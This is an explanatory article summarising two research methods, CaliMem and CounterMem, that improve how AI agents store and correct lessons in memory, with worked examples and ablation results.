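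*CALIMEM* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents CaliMem, a remedy for lessons that are too general. The agents chose which half of a biological dataset to train another model on, and could test 15 selections. The agent's memory held both evidence and claims about what the evidence meant.

In one task, an agent was already filtering the data by confidence. It then added rebalancing, which evens out the number of examples of each cell type, and the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent stored the claim that rebalancing does not help and stopped considering it. But the agent had tested rebalancing only in combination with that filter. Each score also came from a single training run, so the small fall might have been chance.

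CaliMem makes the agent predict the score before each test and compare it with the result:

prediction error = observed score − predicted score

In the researchers' illustration, the agent predicts that rebalancing will add 0.01 to the score, but the score falls by 0.007. The error prompts the agent to check which assumption was wrong. It concludes that rebalancing conflicts with the filter, and later tries rebalancing without the filter. The agent could still draw the wrong conclusion, because a prediction error doesn't show what caused it.

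Li, Li and colleagues tested the parts separately with Claude Opus 4.8. The figures are gains in points over an agent with neither part:

| Addition | Protein task | Single-cell task |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | +0.44 | +1.71 |
| Predictions | −0.09 | +0.54 |
| Both | +0.98 | +3.36 |

Memory helped even without predictions, despite the overgeneral claims. Predictions helped most when the agent had a lasting record to correct. In the settings where the researchers tracked progress, CaliMem matched the basic agent's final score using at most a third of the tests, such as five from a budget of 15. The researchers measured the best score within a fixed number of tests, so the agents may have searched more widely but could not search for longer.

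### Checking advice before storing it

*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, September 2026) describes a method that checks a lesson before storing it, for tasks where software can test an action, such as database queries and proofs. After an action fails, the method tries up to four small changes to it from a copy of the same starting state. If one does better, the method stores the original action, the correction, both results and the conditions under which the correction applies.

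For example, an agent asked for people aged "at least 18" might wrongly search for ages above 18. The stored correction is to include 18 when a request uses wording such as "at least". It should not be applied to a later request for people "strictly above 18".

Pu and colleagues separated the effects of checking and storing using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. The table shows the gain in percentage points for a ReAct agent and a Reflexion agent:

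| Version | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Stores advice without checking it | +5.2 | +2.1 |
| Checks alternatives but doesn't store them | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| Checks and stores | +18.5 | +8.2 |

For both agents, the full method's gain was larger than the gains of the two partial versions combined. Stored advice helps more when it is right, and storing it lets later tasks benefit from the checking. Unchecked advice also increased the number of tests the agents ran per solved task, from 9.6 to 10.4 for ReAct, while the full method reduced it to 7.0. The study measured success and cost but not exploration depth, so the agents may have needed less exploration because they already had the correction.

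Even correct advice can harm an agent that applies it in the wrong situation. Attaching the stored corrections to the wrong decisions turned the gains into losses of about one point. On tasks that resembled earlier ones but required a different action, removing the stored conditions raised the rate of harmful use from 11.8% to 34.2%.
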